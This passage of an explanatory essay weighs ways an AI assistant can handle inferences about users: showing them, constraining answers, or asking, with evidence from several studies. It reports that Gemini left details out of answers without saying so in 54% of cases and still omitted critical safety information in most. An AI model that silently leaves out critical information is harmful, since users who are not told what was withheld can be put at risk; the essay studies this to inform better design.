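Showing users an inference lets them correct it once. The best evidence for this is Wojtowicz and colleagues' experiment, in which people's edits improved predictions of their later choices. But users have some reading to do and may occasionally be unpleasantly surprised, since the people Monteiro and colleagues interviewed were least comfortable with intrusive inferences they hadn't expected.

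What the assistant shows the user also matters. In a harder test, Cahyono gave models a note that the user was anxious and liked short answers, along with a request to keep things simple. When the models were also told to keep critical information and to say when they had left out details, the share of Gemini's answers that left things out without saying so fell from 54% to 5%. But 58% of its answers still lacked something critical, compared with 68% before. A user who is told only that there are more details may not realise that one of them is about carbon monoxide. Showing users the note would at least let them delete it.

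Asking lets the assistant hear from the person who knows best before it acts on a mistake. Milli and colleagues' survey suggests this is useful, because it revealed a dislike of political tweets that the engagement ranking didn't reflect. But participants had to answer several questions about each of about twenty tweets, and the researchers couldn't rule out that some got tired and answered carelessly. An assistant that asked about every inference would soon get careless answers too, so it makes sense to ask only when a mistake would be serious or would affect many later replies.

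None of the three works well for the deleted question about quitting, because each would reveal that the assistant had read the draft. An assistant could instead ask everyone who wants help with a CV whether they would also like to talk through the decision to change jobs. People with no doubts about changing jobs would spend a few seconds answering, and the company wouldn't need to record anything people delete.
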